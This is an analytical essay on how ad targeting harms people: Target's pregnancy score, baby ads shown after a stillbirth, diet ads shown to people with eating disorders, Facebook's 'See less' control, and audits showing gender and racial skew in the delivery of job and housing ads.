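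Duhigg does not give the formula or the error rate. The 87% chance of pregnancy in his article is for a fictional shopper whom a Target employee described as an illustration. The method was probably not very advanced. Chain Store Age's *Target knows all about you … sort of*, a defence of the company in the retail trade press, calls it "fairly crude by today's standards". In *Target, Pregnancy, and Predictive Analytics, Part II*, Abbott, who builds predictive models, infers from the words "observed", "noticed" and "noted" in Duhigg's description that the analysts looked at each pattern and asked whether it made sense. A reporter's choice of verbs is weak evidence, but the inference fits the rest of the account.

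The known cases came from the registry, so they covered only women who were happy for the shop to know they were pregnant. The marketers also wanted to find pregnant women who would rather the shop didn't know. Those women may shop differently, or pay in cash and leave less of a record, so a model that works well on the registry could do worse on them.

Pole ran the model on every regular female shopper in Target's national database and produced a list of tens of thousands who were probably pregnant. In October 2010 he described the project in a keynote at Siegel's conference, *How Target Gets the Most out of Its Guest Data to Improve Marketing ROI* (Pole, 2010). According to a summary in *Predictive Analytics World Had the Target Story First* (Abbott, 2012), the models added 30% to the number of women Target already knew were pregnant, either from the registry or because they had said so.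 If the summary is right, most of the women Target treated as pregnant, about 100 of every 130, had disclosed it themselves.

### How Target disguised the coupons

Once Target had the list, someone at the company asked how women would react when they realised how much it knew. Pole told Duhigg that some women would be uncomfortable getting a catalogue that congratulated them on their first child if they had never mentioned a pregnancy, even if sending it was legal.

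The marketing department mailed different combinations of ads to a small random sample of women from the list. An unnamed Target executive told Duhigg that some women reacted badly to the pregnancy products. The company then began to mix in ads for things it thought a pregnant woman would never buy, such as a lawn mower next to the nappies or wineglasses next to the baby clothes. A woman who assumed that everyone on her block had received the same mailer would use the coupons.

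People made this refinement, and the model went on scoring shoppers as before. They judged the new layout partly by whether women used the coupons, which is an engagement signal. Coupon use is a poor proxy for consent, because a woman who doesn't know that a shop has inferred her pregnancy can't object. The new layout dealt with the bad reactions but left the inference in place. An automated system that chose layouts by coupon use might well have produced the same disguise without anyone deciding to hide anything.

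Kaiser Fung, a data analyst who spent years developing similar methods for retailers, has another explanation for the mixed coupons. Quoted in *Big Data* (Harford, 2014), he thinks Target mixed its offers because it knew that many of the recipients weren't pregnant. Both explanations could be true, since wineglasses disguise the purpose of the mailing and also give everyone else something to buy. The executive, speaking anonymously, described the company's own reasoning, while Fung inferred it from his experience elsewhere.

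It is also unclear how well the campaign worked. Duhigg writes that sales of baby products "exploded" soon after it began, but Target did not publish figures for that department. He reports that the whole company's revenue grew from $44 billion in 2002 to $67 billion in 2010, but it had many other reasons to grow. Duhigg reports no test of how much the coupons increased sales.

### The father near Minneapolis

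The best-known part of the article is a story about a teenager. Duhigg writes that about a year after Pole built the model, a man walked into a Target outside Minneapolis with coupons for baby clothes and cribs. The company had mailed them to his daughter, who was still in high school. He asked the manager whether Target was trying to encourage her to get pregnant. The manager apologised, and phoned a few days later to apologise again. By then the father had talked to his daughter, and he told the manager she was due in August.

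Duhigg attributes the story to an employee who took part in the conversation. He does not name the employee, the father or the daughter, and he doesn't say that he spoke to the family or saw the mailer. Even if the conversation happened as described, it would not show why the daughter got the coupons. A shop employee could know what the father said without knowing how head office had chosen the address. The daughter might have signed up for the registry herself, or Target might have sent the same mailer to many households.

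Duhigg never says that the model picked her out, though the placement of the story suggests it. Later versions state it as fact. Forbes headlined its summary "How Target Figured Out A Teen Girl Was Pregnant Before Her Father Did". Even Harford, in an article that warns against believing too much of this story, writes that Target worked out she was pregnant from her purchases of unscented wipes and magnesium supplements, although Duhigg's article does not say what she bought.

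Those who have questioned the story include Colin Fraser and Siegel, who had introduced Duhigg to Pole. Siegel objects that the article implies a link between the story and the prediction project without substantiating it. According to Piatetsky, Siegel also argued that if Target hid its baby ads among unrelated ones, the mailing shouldn't have caught the father's attention, so perhaps the daughter had ended up in the wrong marketing segment. This argument depends on dates that Duhigg does not give, since the father's visit could have come before Target began disguising the coupons. The mailer the article describes, with maternity clothes, nursery furniture and smiling infants, does not sound disguised.

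The story may be true, but it is best treated as an unverified report, not as evidence that the model could detect a pregnancy that a family had missed. The evidence that Target built the score is much stronger, because Pole described the work to Duhigg and at the conference.

### False alarms

Fung's main complaint about the story is that nobody hears about the women who received baby coupons but weren't pregnant. A calculation shows how many there could be, though all its figures are assumptions because Target has not published the model's accuracy.

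Suppose Target scores one million women, 3% of whom are pregnant, and sends a $1 booklet to everyone above a cut-off score. A low cut-off reaches 80% of the pregnant women and 5% of the others, while a high cut-off reaches 40% and 0.5%.

| | Low cut-off | High cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Pregnant women on the list | 24,000 | 12,000 |
| Other women on the list | 48,500 | 4,850 |
| Share of the list who are pregnant | 33% | 71% |
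| Profit if each pregnant recipient brings in $10 | $167,500 | $103,150 |

With the low cut-off, the model classifies about 95% of the million women correctly, but two-thirds of the women on its list are not pregnant. Overall accuracy means little here, because predicting that nobody is pregnant would be right 97% of the time. The list contains more wrong predictions than right ones because far more of the million women are not pregnant than are. For 87% of the list to be pregnant, as in the example of the fictional shopper, a model that still caught 80% of pregnancies could wrongly flag only about one in 270 of the women who are not pregnant.

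A list that is mostly wrong can still make money. If Target mailed all one million women, each pregnant recipient would have to bring in more than $33 to cover the cost. With the low cut-off, the figure is about $3. Harford likewise warns against confusing profitability with omniscience. In this example the less accurate list is more profitable, because each extra coupon sent to a woman who isn't pregnant costs the shop only a dollar. Most of these women just get a useless coupon, but it could be painful for someone who has been trying for years to have a child, and the shop's accounts do not record that distress.

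The same arithmetic makes the father's story less remarkable. If Target had sent baby coupons to 100,000 women at random, about 3,000 of them would have been pregnant, and some of those would not yet have told their families.

### A category with a name

The marketers explicitly asked Pole to identify pregnant women, and he gave them a score with pregnancy in its name. His colleagues could therefore see what the list contained and ask how the women on it would feel.

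People may not object to a score even when its name says what it predicts. When Pole described the pregnancy project in his talk, Siegel looked round the audience for a reaction and saw none. The outcry came more than a year later, after the article appeared. Chain Store Age argued that it was overdone, since retailers commonly analysed shopping baskets and pregnant women "are usually pretty easy to spot". That defence overlooks the project's aim, which was to reach women before other retailers knew they were pregnant.

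The name also appears in the Washington State Attorney General's guidance on the state's My Health My Data Act. *Protecting Washingtonians Personal Health Data and Privacy* uses a retailer's "pregnancy prediction score", which the media reported in 2012, as an example of protected health data. The act covers the score, even though the retailer worked it out from ordinary purchases, because it protects information that a company infers from other data and uses to link a person to a health condition. The governor signed the act in April 2023, and companies had to comply with most of it by the end of March 2024, according to *Confused About the Washington My Health My Data Act?* (2023), a guide by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

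It is less clear how such a rule would apply to an ad system that only predicts clicks. The system might show crib ads to the same women at the same stage of pregnancy, but its records would contain no pregnancy score for a regulator to ask about. Target could have deleted its score, left teenagers off the list, or mailed only women who had joined the registry, but the operator of a click model would first have to discover that the model was singling out pregnant women.

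## Baby ads after a stillbirth, diet ads after an eating disorder

Gillian Brockell, a video editor at The Washington Post, was 32 weeks pregnant when her son died in November 2018. On 11 December she posted an open letter on Twitter to Facebook, Instagram, Twitter and the credit-monitoring company Experian about the baby ads she kept seeing. She complained that the companies had detected her pregnancy without being asked to, but had failed to detect that it had ended.

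The Mighty's *Woman's Open Letter After Her Son's Stillbirth Captures How Painful Social Media* reprints the letter, in which she lists the signals she thinks she gave of her pregnancy. She had used Instagram hashtags such as #babybump, clicked once or twice on Facebook ads for maternity wear, and posted her thanks after a baby shower. She had searched Google for a maternity dress and crib-safe paint, and had set up an Amazon registry with her due date, 24 January. She also lists later signals of her loss. She searched for "baby not moving", went silent for three days, and posted an announcement with the words "heartbroken" and "stillborn", to which friends replied with about two hundred teardrop emoticons.

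When she came home from hospital, her feeds still showed maternity shops and nursery trinkets. She clicked to hide the ads, saying they were not relevant to her. She then got ads for nursing bras, strollers and ways to get a baby to sleep through the night. Finally, Experian emailed her an invitation to "finish registering" her son for credit tracking, though she had never started.

In the letter, Brockell states as fact that the algorithm "decides you've given birth". She was more careful in BuzzFeed News' *This Mom Of A Stillborn Baby Is Calling On Tech Companies*, where she said that it "seemed" to have learned this. Her account of the ads is first-hand, but her explanation for them is an inference, and others are possible. Her due date was about six weeks away on the day of the letter, so a shop that knew the date might have moved on from maternity dresses to strollers whatever she clicked.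 Some of the shops may also have targeted her themselves, through a customer list or a tracking pixel. Nobody has shown that Facebook received her Google searches or her due date from Amazon, and she presents the Amazon part as a bet in the letter.

Rob Goldman, Facebook's vice president for ads, apologised to Brockell the next day. He pointed her to a setting that hid ads on topics people might find painful, which he said still needed improvement. According to The Mighty, it covered only alcohol, pets and parenting. Brockell found the setting and switched it on, though she told BuzzFeed News that it was needlessly complicated. An ad about adoption then appeared in her feed. She had not searched for adoption, and perhaps Facebook did not classify such ads as parenting. Another user told her and Goldman that he had hidden pet ads after his dog died, but they kept coming.

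Brockell wanted baby ads to stop without her having to ask. She argued that if a company showed them because of what she shared, it should also stop showing them when she used a word such as "stillbirth" in a post. Goldman said Facebook would consider it. The drawback is that a platform would have to search people's posts for bereavements and keep some record of what it found, which is more sensitive information than an interest in strollers. Brockell answered that companies already made inferences of this kind when they had something to sell.

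### Why the ads keep coming

A pregnancy leaves months of commercial traces as expectant parents read about, compare and buy products, but a loss leaves few because there is almost nothing to buy. HuffPost UK's *This Is What It's Like To Be Targeted By Baby Ads* describes the case of Melissa Elliott, who began googling advice as soon as she knew she was pregnant. She says ads for prams and baby products appeared almost at once. The maternity ads continued after her twins died at sixteen and a half weeks.

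People who lose a pregnancy leave other traces when they look for information online. For *Internet-Based Information Behavior After Pregnancy Loss*, Andalibi and Bowen (2022) interviewed nine American women about where they looked for information after their loss. One wanted to know immediately how much blood loss was too much, and searched old forum posts for the answer. Others used Facebook groups, fertility apps and pregnancy forums, and some of their questions were about conceiving again. A model that relies on which pages and groups a person visits could mistake much of this activity for a continuing pregnancy.

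The old signals also fade slowly. Meta's current models learn from long histories, and an ignored ad is weak evidence of a change because nearly everyone ignores nearly every ad. Suppose, for illustration, that 0.6% of women in late pregnancy lose the baby, which is roughly the American rate on Brockell's figure of 24,000 stillbirths a year, and that mothers of newborns click on 2% of the baby ads they see and bereaved mothers on 0.2%. About 90% of bereaved mothers would ignore 50 baby ads in a row, but so would 36% of the others. If a woman does this, the chance that she has lost her baby therefore rises only from 0.6% to 1.5%, and the click rate a model should predict for her falls only from 1.99% to 1.97%.

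Hiding an ad is a stronger signal than ignoring it, but the click doesn't show why someone hid it. A maternity ad stops being relevant after a stillbirth, but also after a healthy birth, which is far more common. Suppose 40% of the bereaved mothers hide a maternity ad as irrelevant, and 5% of the mothers with a newborn do the same because they no longer need the clothes. Of the 521 women who hide one, 497 have a baby at home. A model trained on what these women click on next would learn to show them nursing bras, producing the sequence Brockell described, although Goldman did not say in his reply whether anything like this had happened.

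Here the system does harm because it fails to separate bereaved parents from other parents, whereas in the job-loss example the model did harm by picking out the people the ad hurt. The system treats past interest in baby products as a sign of present need, but for bereaved parents that sign is out of date. If they rarely click on stroller ads, a model that predicted clicks better would show them fewer, and Brockell, the advertiser and the platform would all gain. But the two companies would gain very little. In the example above, the bereaved make up 0.6% of the audience, so the advertiser could waste every one of those views and barely notice.

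### Interviews after a pregnancy loss

Nazanin Andalibi, a researcher at the University of Michigan, has studied how people experience this. *Sensemaking and Coping After Pregnancy Loss* (2021) draws on in-depth interviews with women in the United States who had recently lost a pregnancy. They were looking for signs that their reactions were normal, and online spaces both helped and hindered them. The women felt that algorithms got in the way by treating every wanted pregnancy as if it would go to plan. The paper calls the resulting harm "algorithmic symbolic annihilation", meaning that a system gives authority to the experiences it accounts for and makes the ones it leaves out seem rare.

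*Pregnancy apps and online spaces fail to support individuals grieving* (University of Michigan School of Information, 2021), Andalibi's summary for a general audience, quotes a participant who kept getting ads for maternity clothes. Another couldn't find a way to record her miscarriage in her pregnancy app, so it kept sending her weekly comparisons between her baby and a piece of fruit. *Symbolic Annihilation through Design* (Andalibi, 2021) examined the features of 166 pregnancy-related apps. Of these, 72% made no allowance for loss, 18% let users report a loss but offered no support, and the remaining 10% only linked to outside sources. Even when an app has an option to report a loss, it can be hard to find. *Pregnancy Apps and the Silencing of Loss*, in which two sisters examine their own experience of such apps, compares the option in Pregnancy+ to the unsubscribe button in spam.

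A woman may have no way to tell a pregnancy app that her pregnancy has ended so that its messages stop. This is a design choice, and the developer can fix it by adding a button. But an ad system gets its information from many sources, and a loss reported to one may not reach the others.

The interviews are few, and the participants are not typical. Andalibi recruited for the study of information seeking, which may draw on the same interviews, by sharing a screening survey through her own social media accounts. The survey got 49 responses, and nine women went on to interviews that averaged an hour and a half. They were between 31 and 42, eight were white, most had an advanced degree, and all but one had a household income of at least $75,000. Interviews like these are a reasonable way to learn what the experience can be like, but they don't show how many people have it.

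### Weight-loss ads and disordered eating

Gak, Olojo and Salehi (2022), in *The Distressing Ads That Persist*, interviewed 21 people with histories of dieting, unhealthy body stigma or disordered eating between December 2020 and March 2021. Most came from Reddit communities devoted to Intuitive Eating, an approach that rejects diets and teaches people to eat by hunger and fullness. They were 19 to 35 years old, 17 were women, and most lived in the United States. The researchers offered each participant a choice of two typical weight-loss ads and asked why they thought they might have received the one they chose. They then showed six short comics of a user responding to such an ad, for example by ignoring, muting or reporting it or by arguing in the comments, and asked which of these responses the participant had tried.

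Several participants blamed the ads on data from a period of their lives that they had left behind. One 25-year-old felt the ads were still aimed at the person she had been at 15, when her eating disorder took hold, and she was almost insulted that they still worked on her. Others thought their recovery had prompted the ads. People who followed Intuitive Eating accounts, which use words like "diet" and "nutrition", reported seeing ads for losing weight. One woman who looked up stretching got ads for yoga to shrink her stomach.

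The harms participants described included shame, anxiety about food, and finding it harder to tell whether they actually wanted to exercise. One took up intermittent fasting after an ad led her to a quiz with a question about when she had last been at her ideal weight. Another saw an ad for rapid weight-loss pills when she was too young to buy them. An older friend bought them for her, and they made her ill.

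These last two ads did what their advertisers wanted, and here the case parts company with Brockell's. Gak and colleagues point out that eating disorders are often "egosyntonic", meaning that people value their own symptoms, and some participants regarded their clicks on diet ads as part of the illness. If that is common, the disorder both raises the click rate and makes the click harmful, as job loss did in the worked example. One participant had learned from experience that clicking made it worse, so she stopped. (Repeated exposure after a click comes up again with scam ads.)

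Hiding the ads did not help much. A participant who hid one thought she might not see that exact ad again, but similar ones kept appearing. Participants thought reporting worked better. One woman reported every weight-loss ad she saw as offensive and believed they became rarer. But the menu of reasons annoyed people because they had to say what was wrong with the ad, and often nothing about it would trouble anyone else. One participant thought her own discomfort "should be reason enough".

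*Recovery in a disordered world*, a report by the British eating disorder charity Beat, describes a larger survey with similar results. Of 182 people with experience of eating disorders who were asked about online advertising, 64% said they felt personally targeted by harmful ads. Many participants in Beat's research rejected the idea that ads had caused their illness, which some found trivialising, and said instead that ads kept it going or got in the way of recovery. A smaller group said ads had played a more direct part, including one person whose disorder "spiraled" after buying diet pills from a pop-up.

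None of this shows how the ad systems chose their audience. A person can report that an ad appeared and how it felt, but she can't see the advertiser's settings, the estimated action rates, or the feed she would have had without her history. Diet ads go to many young women, and someone in recovery may also notice and remember ads that others scroll past. Gak and colleagues mostly present their participants' explanations as beliefs, but they sometimes adopt them, as when they state that the algorithm "conflates" dieting with its opposite. That may well be true, but their evidence is that several people who follow anti-diet accounts get diet ads, which we'd also expect if the system had used only their age and gender.

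The researchers recruited from communities that already discussed the harms of diet culture, because people often fail to recognise slow, repeated harm until they have talked about it with others. This made the interviews richer but filled the sample with people who had already concluded that the ads were harmful. The researchers interviewed each person only once, so they could not observe the effects building up or wearing off.

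Researchers have to record the ads people see to learn about the system itself. Ali and colleagues recorded ads for a panel of Facebook users, but those records don't show which users are recovering from an eating disorder. The two kinds of study need to be combined, which would mean asking people with a sensitive history to hand over their feeds.

In July 2021 Pinterest, which participants had named as a source of harmful ads, banned all weight-loss ads. A ban protects people in a hidden category without anyone having to identify them or work out why they see the ads. But it also removes the ads for people who would have welcomed them, and it is hard to imagine a platform banning ads for baby clothes.

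### Does "See less" work?

Facebook introduced its current control, "See less", in 2021. It tells users who mark a topic to expect fewer ads about it, and says that advertisers can no longer target them by their interest in it. *Why am I Still Seeing This* (Castleman and Korolova, 2024) tested this promise with a randomised experiment on two topics, parenting and body weight control.

The researchers recruited 201 Facebook users through Prolific, a site for paid research participants. Everyone in the parenting group lived with a child under ten, and everyone in the weight group had dieted at some point. Each person shared up to 22 ads over three rounds about a week apart. Many saw no ads on their topic at first, so the researchers asked them to visit the websites of advertisers such as Pampers or WeightWatchers. Then 46 people in the parenting group and 28 in the weight group, chosen at random,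 marked their topic "See less". The others did nothing. The table gives the average share of ads on the topic, with a partly related ad counting as half.

| Group | Before | Right after | A week later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parenting, "See less" | 16.3% | 10.8% | 13.9% |
| Parenting, control | 13.0% | 12.3% | 19.1% |
| Body weight, "See less" | 3.8% | 6.0% | 11.4% |
| Body weight, control | 2.9% | 12.0% | 16.1% |

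Neither difference between the "See less" group and its control group was statistically significant. Castleman and Korolova conclude that "See less" is ineffective, which is slightly stronger than their data support. In both topics, people who used it did better than those who didn't by several percentage points, and with so few people and about seven ads each per round, the study could easily miss a modest effect. A large effect is unlikely. People who marked weight ads "See less" still ended up with about three times the share they started with, probably because of the websites they had visited, though the researchers did not randomise the visits.

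Among parents who used the control, it worked less well for women aged 25 to 45, the group most likely to need it after a stillbirth. Their share of parenting ads rose from 15.5% to 18.3%, while the other parents' share fell from 18.7% to 4.1%. The result is fairly weak, since it only narrowly passes the study's lenient threshold after correction for multiple tests, and nothing similar appeared for body weight.

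Castleman and Korolova suspect that the control no longer matches how ads are targeted. Blocking an interest category works when an advertiser picks that category. But advertisers using Meta's Advantage+ tools can let Meta choose the audience, and then there may be no category to block. The explanations that Facebook attaches to ads are consistent with this. Most explanations on the topic-related ads in the last round listed only generic facts, such as being over 18 and living in the United States. The same was true of 67% of the explanations on ads for local businesses, which one would expect to mention at least the town. But the explanations don't show whether an advertiser used Advantage+, so the link remains a hypothesis.

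The data come from early 2024, and Meta has since rebuilt much of the software that ranks its ads, so the figures may not describe how the control performs in 2026. If the suspicion is right, the rebuild has made the problem worse, because a stored embedding gives a topic setting even less to act on. A control that acted on the ads themselves, by recognising a stroller ad and keeping it out of the auction, would not depend on how the system had chosen the person.

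### Period apps, chatbots and visible comments

Since Brockell's letter, the disputes have moved to more intimate data. In August 2025 a federal jury in San Francisco found that Meta had violated California's Invasion of Privacy Act by recording, without consent, what users entered in Flo, a period-tracking app. Flo had built Meta's software kit into the app, and the kit sent Meta information about users' activity. Meta disputed the verdict and said that its terms forbid developers to send it health information. The verdict concerned data collection and does not establish which ads any particular woman saw as a result.

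Data of this kind could in principle help with the problem Brockell described. When a woman stops logging a pregnancy and starts logging periods again, her entries show signs of a loss that her shopping does not. But few people would want an ad company to have this data, even to spare them such ads.

Since 16 December 2025, Meta has also used what people tell its assistant, Meta AI, to choose the posts and ads they see in most countries. When it announced the change that October, it said it would not use conversations about certain topics for ads, including health, religion, politics and sexual orientation. This protects people only when Meta recognises the topic, which is plain in a conversation about a stillbirth but less obvious in a request for very low-calorie recipes or for advice on selling an unused cot.

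Advertisers can draw inferences too. Li (2026), in *Attribute Inference from Interactive Targeted Ads*, asks what an advertiser could learn from seeing which people react to its ads or comment on them. Because the advertiser chose who was eligible to see each ad, a response from a named person is a small piece of evidence about that person. This evidence adds up over many campaigns, as the weak evidence from habits did in the job-loss example.

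Li tested this in a simulation with 8,000 users, some of whom had a hidden label for an interest in health. After 160 campaigns, the attack could correctly rank a user with the label against one without it about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The average user had left only about one visible response, and the attack reached 70% confidence for just 17% of people. Targeting narrower groups did not help the advertiser, because too few people saw each ad. The simulation involved no real platform or people, so it shows that information could leak this way but gives little idea of how much does.

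One participant in the study by Gak and colleagues used to comment under weight-loss ads, asking for the scientific studies behind their claims and telling other readers how often diets fail. On a platform that shows advertisers who commented, each comment would also add her name to a list of people who respond to diet ads. In Li's simulation, the simplest and most effective defence was to give the advertiser only the total number of responses, without names. The attack then did no better than chance.

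## Job and housing ads on Facebook

A job or housing ad can do harm by not reaching someone who would have answered it, whereas baby ads and diet ads can hurt the people who see them. This harm is hard to notice, since a woman who never sees an ad for a warehouse job doesn't know she missed it, and the employer doesn't learn who wasn't shown it. Researchers can still study it more easily than harm to users who have just lost a job or a baby, whom an outsider can't identify. Facebook tells advertisers the gender of the people an ad reached, and there are ways to estimate their race. US federal law also explicitly prohibits discrimination by race or gender in the marketing of housing, jobs and credit.

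### One audience, many ads

Ali and colleagues, whose 2019 paper distinguishes ad targeting from ad delivery, bought hundreds of Facebook ads as ordinary customers for a little over $8,500. In most of their experiments, they ran several ads at the same time, with the same budget and target audience, and varied only the content. The ads therefore all faced the same competition, such as a rival advertiser paying a lot to reach women that day. If one ad still reached mostly men and another mostly women, the difference had to start with how the platform treated the content.

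Facebook does not report the race of people who see an ad, so the researchers used location as a proxy. North Carolina publishes voter records that include race and address. The researchers uploaded a list of 400,000 white voters from around Wilmington and Raleigh and 400,000 Black voters from other parts of the state, including Charlotte and Greensboro. If someone around Charlotte saw an ad, the researchers counted that person as Black. A second list swapped the regions. About 10% of the ads went to people outside all of these areas, whose race the researchers could not infer.

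Researchers advertised eleven kinds of job on Facebook, each with five different pictures, and linked every ad to real vacancies. The audience for lumber job ads was 90% male and 72% white. The audience for supermarket cashier ads was 85% female, and the audience for taxi driver ads was 75% Black. Ads for janitors went mostly to women and mostly to Black users.

The figures for gender are more reliable than those for race. All the job ads used a single larger list, in which the white voters lived in one set of regions and the Black voters in another. If people around Raleigh were more interested in lumber jobs than people around Charlotte, the difference would look like a racial skew. The researchers recognised this problem and controlled for it in their housing experiment by running every ad twice, swapping the regions the second time.

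Some racial skew remained even then. The audience for an ad for luxury rentals was about 27% white, compared with 49% for an ad for cheap houses to buy. There was little skew by gender. A lopsided audience is not evidence of skew by itself. An unrelated ad that linked to Google had an audience much like the one for luxury rentals, though the lists contained equal numbers of Black and white voters, possibly because more of the Black voters had Facebook accounts or were online at the time. The researchers therefore relied only on differences between ads that ran together.

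Ali and colleagues bought all of these ads themselves, so the percentages describe their ads and not lumber or housing ads in general. An employer who used a different photograph might have reached a different audience. The researchers also distinguish "skew" from "discrimination", since nobody is wronged when a country music ad reaches mostly white users.

### Pictures that nobody could see

The platform could have produced these skews by first showing each ad to a mixed audience and learning from who clicked, or by judging the ad before anyone saw it. To find out which, Ali and colleagues tested different versions of two ads with an obvious gender lean, one for bodybuilding and one for cosmetics. With only a link and a blank image, the audience was 48% men for the bodybuilding ad and 40% men for the cosmetics ad. Adding text and a headline made little difference. With the picture added,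 the bodybuilding ad's audience was more than 75% men and the cosmetics ad's was more than 90% women.

The skew was there from the start of the run. In another test, the researchers swapped the two pictures after six and a half hours, and within an hour the proportions reversed. Men and women clicked at about the same rates as before the swap, so their reactions don't explain the change.

In the most telling experiment, the researchers chose five images that would stereotypically interest men and five that would interest women, and made each one 98% transparent. The images looked like white squares on a phone or laptop, but the files still contained the pictures. The researchers ran ads with these images alongside ads with the ordinary versions and ads with five blank squares, all with the same text.

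When every adult Facebook user in the United States was eligible to see the ads, men made up about 58% of the audience for the invisible "male" pictures and about 44% for the invisible "female" ones. With a smaller list of eligible users, the shares were 43% and 39%. In both cases, the invisible pictures reached much the same mix of people as the visible ones. Since people saw only a white square, they could not have been responding to the picture, so software must have read the image file and steered the ad accordingly.

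This experiment isolates the effect of Facebook's automated reading of the ad. It does not show how the software learned to connect a picture with men or women, though past clicks on similar pictures are the obvious explanation. The researchers also did not set the ads to seek clicks, because under that objective Facebook raised the contrast and made the pictures visible again. They had to use the "Reach" objective, which aims for as many viewers as possible.

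An employer who picks a stock photograph can therefore change who hears about a job without knowing it. (Uneven delivery also spoils the tests that advertisers run to compare two ads, a problem that comes up again with ad experiments.)

### The price of reaching women

Lambrecht and Tucker (2019), in *Algorithmic Bias?*, explain how an ad can be shown to men more often than women without the ad system learning anything about gender. They studied an ad promoting careers in science and technology, which ran in 191 countries with instructions to show it to men and women alike. Men saw it 20% more often. According to the Technology Policy Institute's *Algorithms overview presentation Fall 2017* (2017), a set of slides on the study, this happened because younger women are a prized audience, and advertisers with more to spend outbid a campaign that treats everyone the same. According to the slides,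 the gap was not caused by women clicking less, using the site less or living in more sexist countries.

In an example with invented figures, an advertiser bids $1 per click and the estimated action rate is 2% for everyone. Leaving aside the quality term, each showing of the ad is worth 2 cents. If the best rival ad is worth 1.8 cents for a man and 2.2 cents for a woman, the ad is shown to the man but not to the woman, even though the system predicts the same response from both. If the advertiser bids $1.20 per click, each showing is worth 2.4 cents and the ad is shown to both.

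The reported price gap between showing ads to women and to men varies a lot by platform. Scientific American's *Science Career Ads Are Disproportionately Seen by Men* reports that a click on Facebook cost about 12 cents for either gender, with women's clicks costing a tiny fraction of a cent more. Tucker argued there that even small differences add up, because software that minimises cost will keep choosing the cheaper viewer. Marginal Revolution's *They modeled this* (2021) gives more figures from the same article. On Instagram, a woman's attention cost $1.74 and a man's 95 cents. On Twitter, $31 bought about 52,000 views by men and $46 bought 66,000 by women, so a view by a woman cost about 17% more. But women saw the Twitter ad more often than men did, so a higher price doesn't always mean fewer views.

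Ali and colleagues tested the price explanation by running one ad with daily budgets from $1 to $50. The audience was more than 55% male at the lowest budgets and less than 45% male at the highest. Only the budget changed, so the market can skew an audience independently of the ad's content. A small charity that advertises a training course may reach fewer women than a large company because it has less money.

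Price can't explain most of the skew in the job ads, because they had equal budgets and ran at the same time. An ad that hardly anyone clicks on does have a low estimated action rate for everybody, so it loses the most expensive viewers first, just as an ad with a low bid would. Because women cost more to reach, a dull job ad could reach fewer of them for this reason alone. But a fiftyfold change in budget moved the male share by only about ten percentage points, while the lumber and cashier ads were about 75 points apart.

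The two explanations, price and the system's predictions, are compatible. Lambrecht and Tucker tested one ad without varying its content, which is a good way to detect an effect of price but can't rule out that predictions played some part. The experiments that varied ad content show that predictions matter a great deal, but not how much of the skew in any other campaign comes from them.

### Jobs that need the same skills

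A platform could defend the lumber result by arguing that more men have the relevant experience. US law allows an employer to prefer people with a qualification that the job really requires, and the platform might say its software did the same. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021) tested this defence in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* by advertising pairs of jobs that need the same skills, at companies whose workforces differ in gender balance.

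One pair of ads was for delivery drivers at Domino's, a pizza chain, and Instacart, a grocery service. Men make up 98% of Domino's drivers, while more than half of Instacart's are women. The ads ran at the same time, to the same audience, with neutral wording and pictures. Because the same people qualify for both jobs, the ads should have reached the same share of women if the platform had chosen who saw them only by qualifications.

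To decide whether a gap was larger than chance would produce, the researchers used a standard test:

Z = (s₁ − s₂) ÷ √[s(1 − s)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here s₁ and s₂ are the shares of women in the two audiences, s is their share in both audiences combined, and n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the audiences. A Z above 1.96 counted as a statistically significant difference. If each audience has 1,000 people, and women make up 52% of one and 45% of the other, Z is 3.1.

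On Facebook, the Domino's ad went to a larger share of men than the Instacart ad. MIT Technology Review's *Facebook's ad algorithms are still excluding women from seeing jobs* (2021) reports the same pattern for the other two pairs of ads, which were for software engineers at Nvidia and Netflix and for sales staff for cars and jewellery. Imana and colleagues found no skew on LinkedIn. Some of the ads had only a few hundred views, so a skew could have gone undetected, but the contrast suggests that an ad platform can deliver job ads without this pattern.

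The design rules out differences in qualification as explanations for the skew and, because the ads ran together, differences in price and in the advertiser's choice of audience, but it can't rule out differences in taste. Women may in fact be more likely to click on the Instacart job, in which case Facebook's prediction was accurate. Imana and colleagues argue that the skew may be unlawful even then, because it reproduces the make-up of the existing workforce. The skew could also sustain itself if men see the pizza job and apply, and the next model learns from their clicks.

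Some responsibility may lie with the advertiser. In these tests the researchers asked Facebook for "conversions", as an employer who wants applicants probably would. The paper leaves open who is liable under US law when an employer asks for likely applicants and the platform's way of finding them discriminates.

### Taking gender out of the inputs

The simplest remedy is to stop the system from using gender, race or age. Facebook tried this in 2019, when it settled a lawsuit by the National Fair Housing Alliance and others. Its lookalike tool finds people who resemble those on an advertiser's list. For housing, job and credit ads, Facebook replaced this tool with a version called Special Ad Audiences, which could not use age, gender, relationship status, religious or political views, school, ZIP code, or the gender a person is interested in.

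In *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019) compared the two tools by uploading deliberately skewed voter lists and advertising Google's search page to the resulting audiences. When the list contained only women, the ordinary tool's audience was 96.1% female, and the audience from the tool that ignored gender was 91.2% female. When the list contained only men, the audiences were more than 99% and more than 95% male, respectively. The two tools gave almost the same results for age.

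For race, the researchers supplied a list of 10,000 Black or white voters, then measured what share of two much larger voter lists, one Black and one white, fell inside the new audience.

| List supplied | Tool | Same race included | Other race included | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black voters | Lookalike | 61.0% | 16.0% | 3.8 |
| Black voters | Special Ad | 62.3% | 12.3% | 5.1 |
| White voters | Lookalike | 42.0% | 16.9% | 2.5 |
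| White voters | Special Ad | 35.8% | 10.4% | 3.4 |

By this ratio the new tool looks more skewed than the old one. That may be due to these particular lists or to the ratio, since the skew was slightly smaller with the new tool when the researchers repeated the test on 20 separate samples for each race. Also, most people in the new audiences were on neither voter list, so their race is unknown. But there is no sign that removing the fields did much to reduce the skew.

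The researchers then took the role of an employer looking for people like its current staff. They used Facebook as the employer and generated millions of possible company email addresses, about 11,000 of which matched real accounts. When they ran a job ad to an audience built from those accounts, 88% of the people it reached were men, and almost half were men between 25 and 34. With an audience built from random phone numbers, 54% were men.

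Sapiezynski and colleagues think this result arises when a complex system has many other inputs related to gender. They do not accuse Facebook of breaking the settlement or of building the tool badly.

A short calculation shows why. Suppose men click on an ad 3% of the time and women 1%, and there are equal numbers of each. If the model isn't told who is a man, the best it can do is weigh the two rates by the chance that a person is one:

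predicted rate = 1% + 2% × (probability that the person is a man, given everything else on record)

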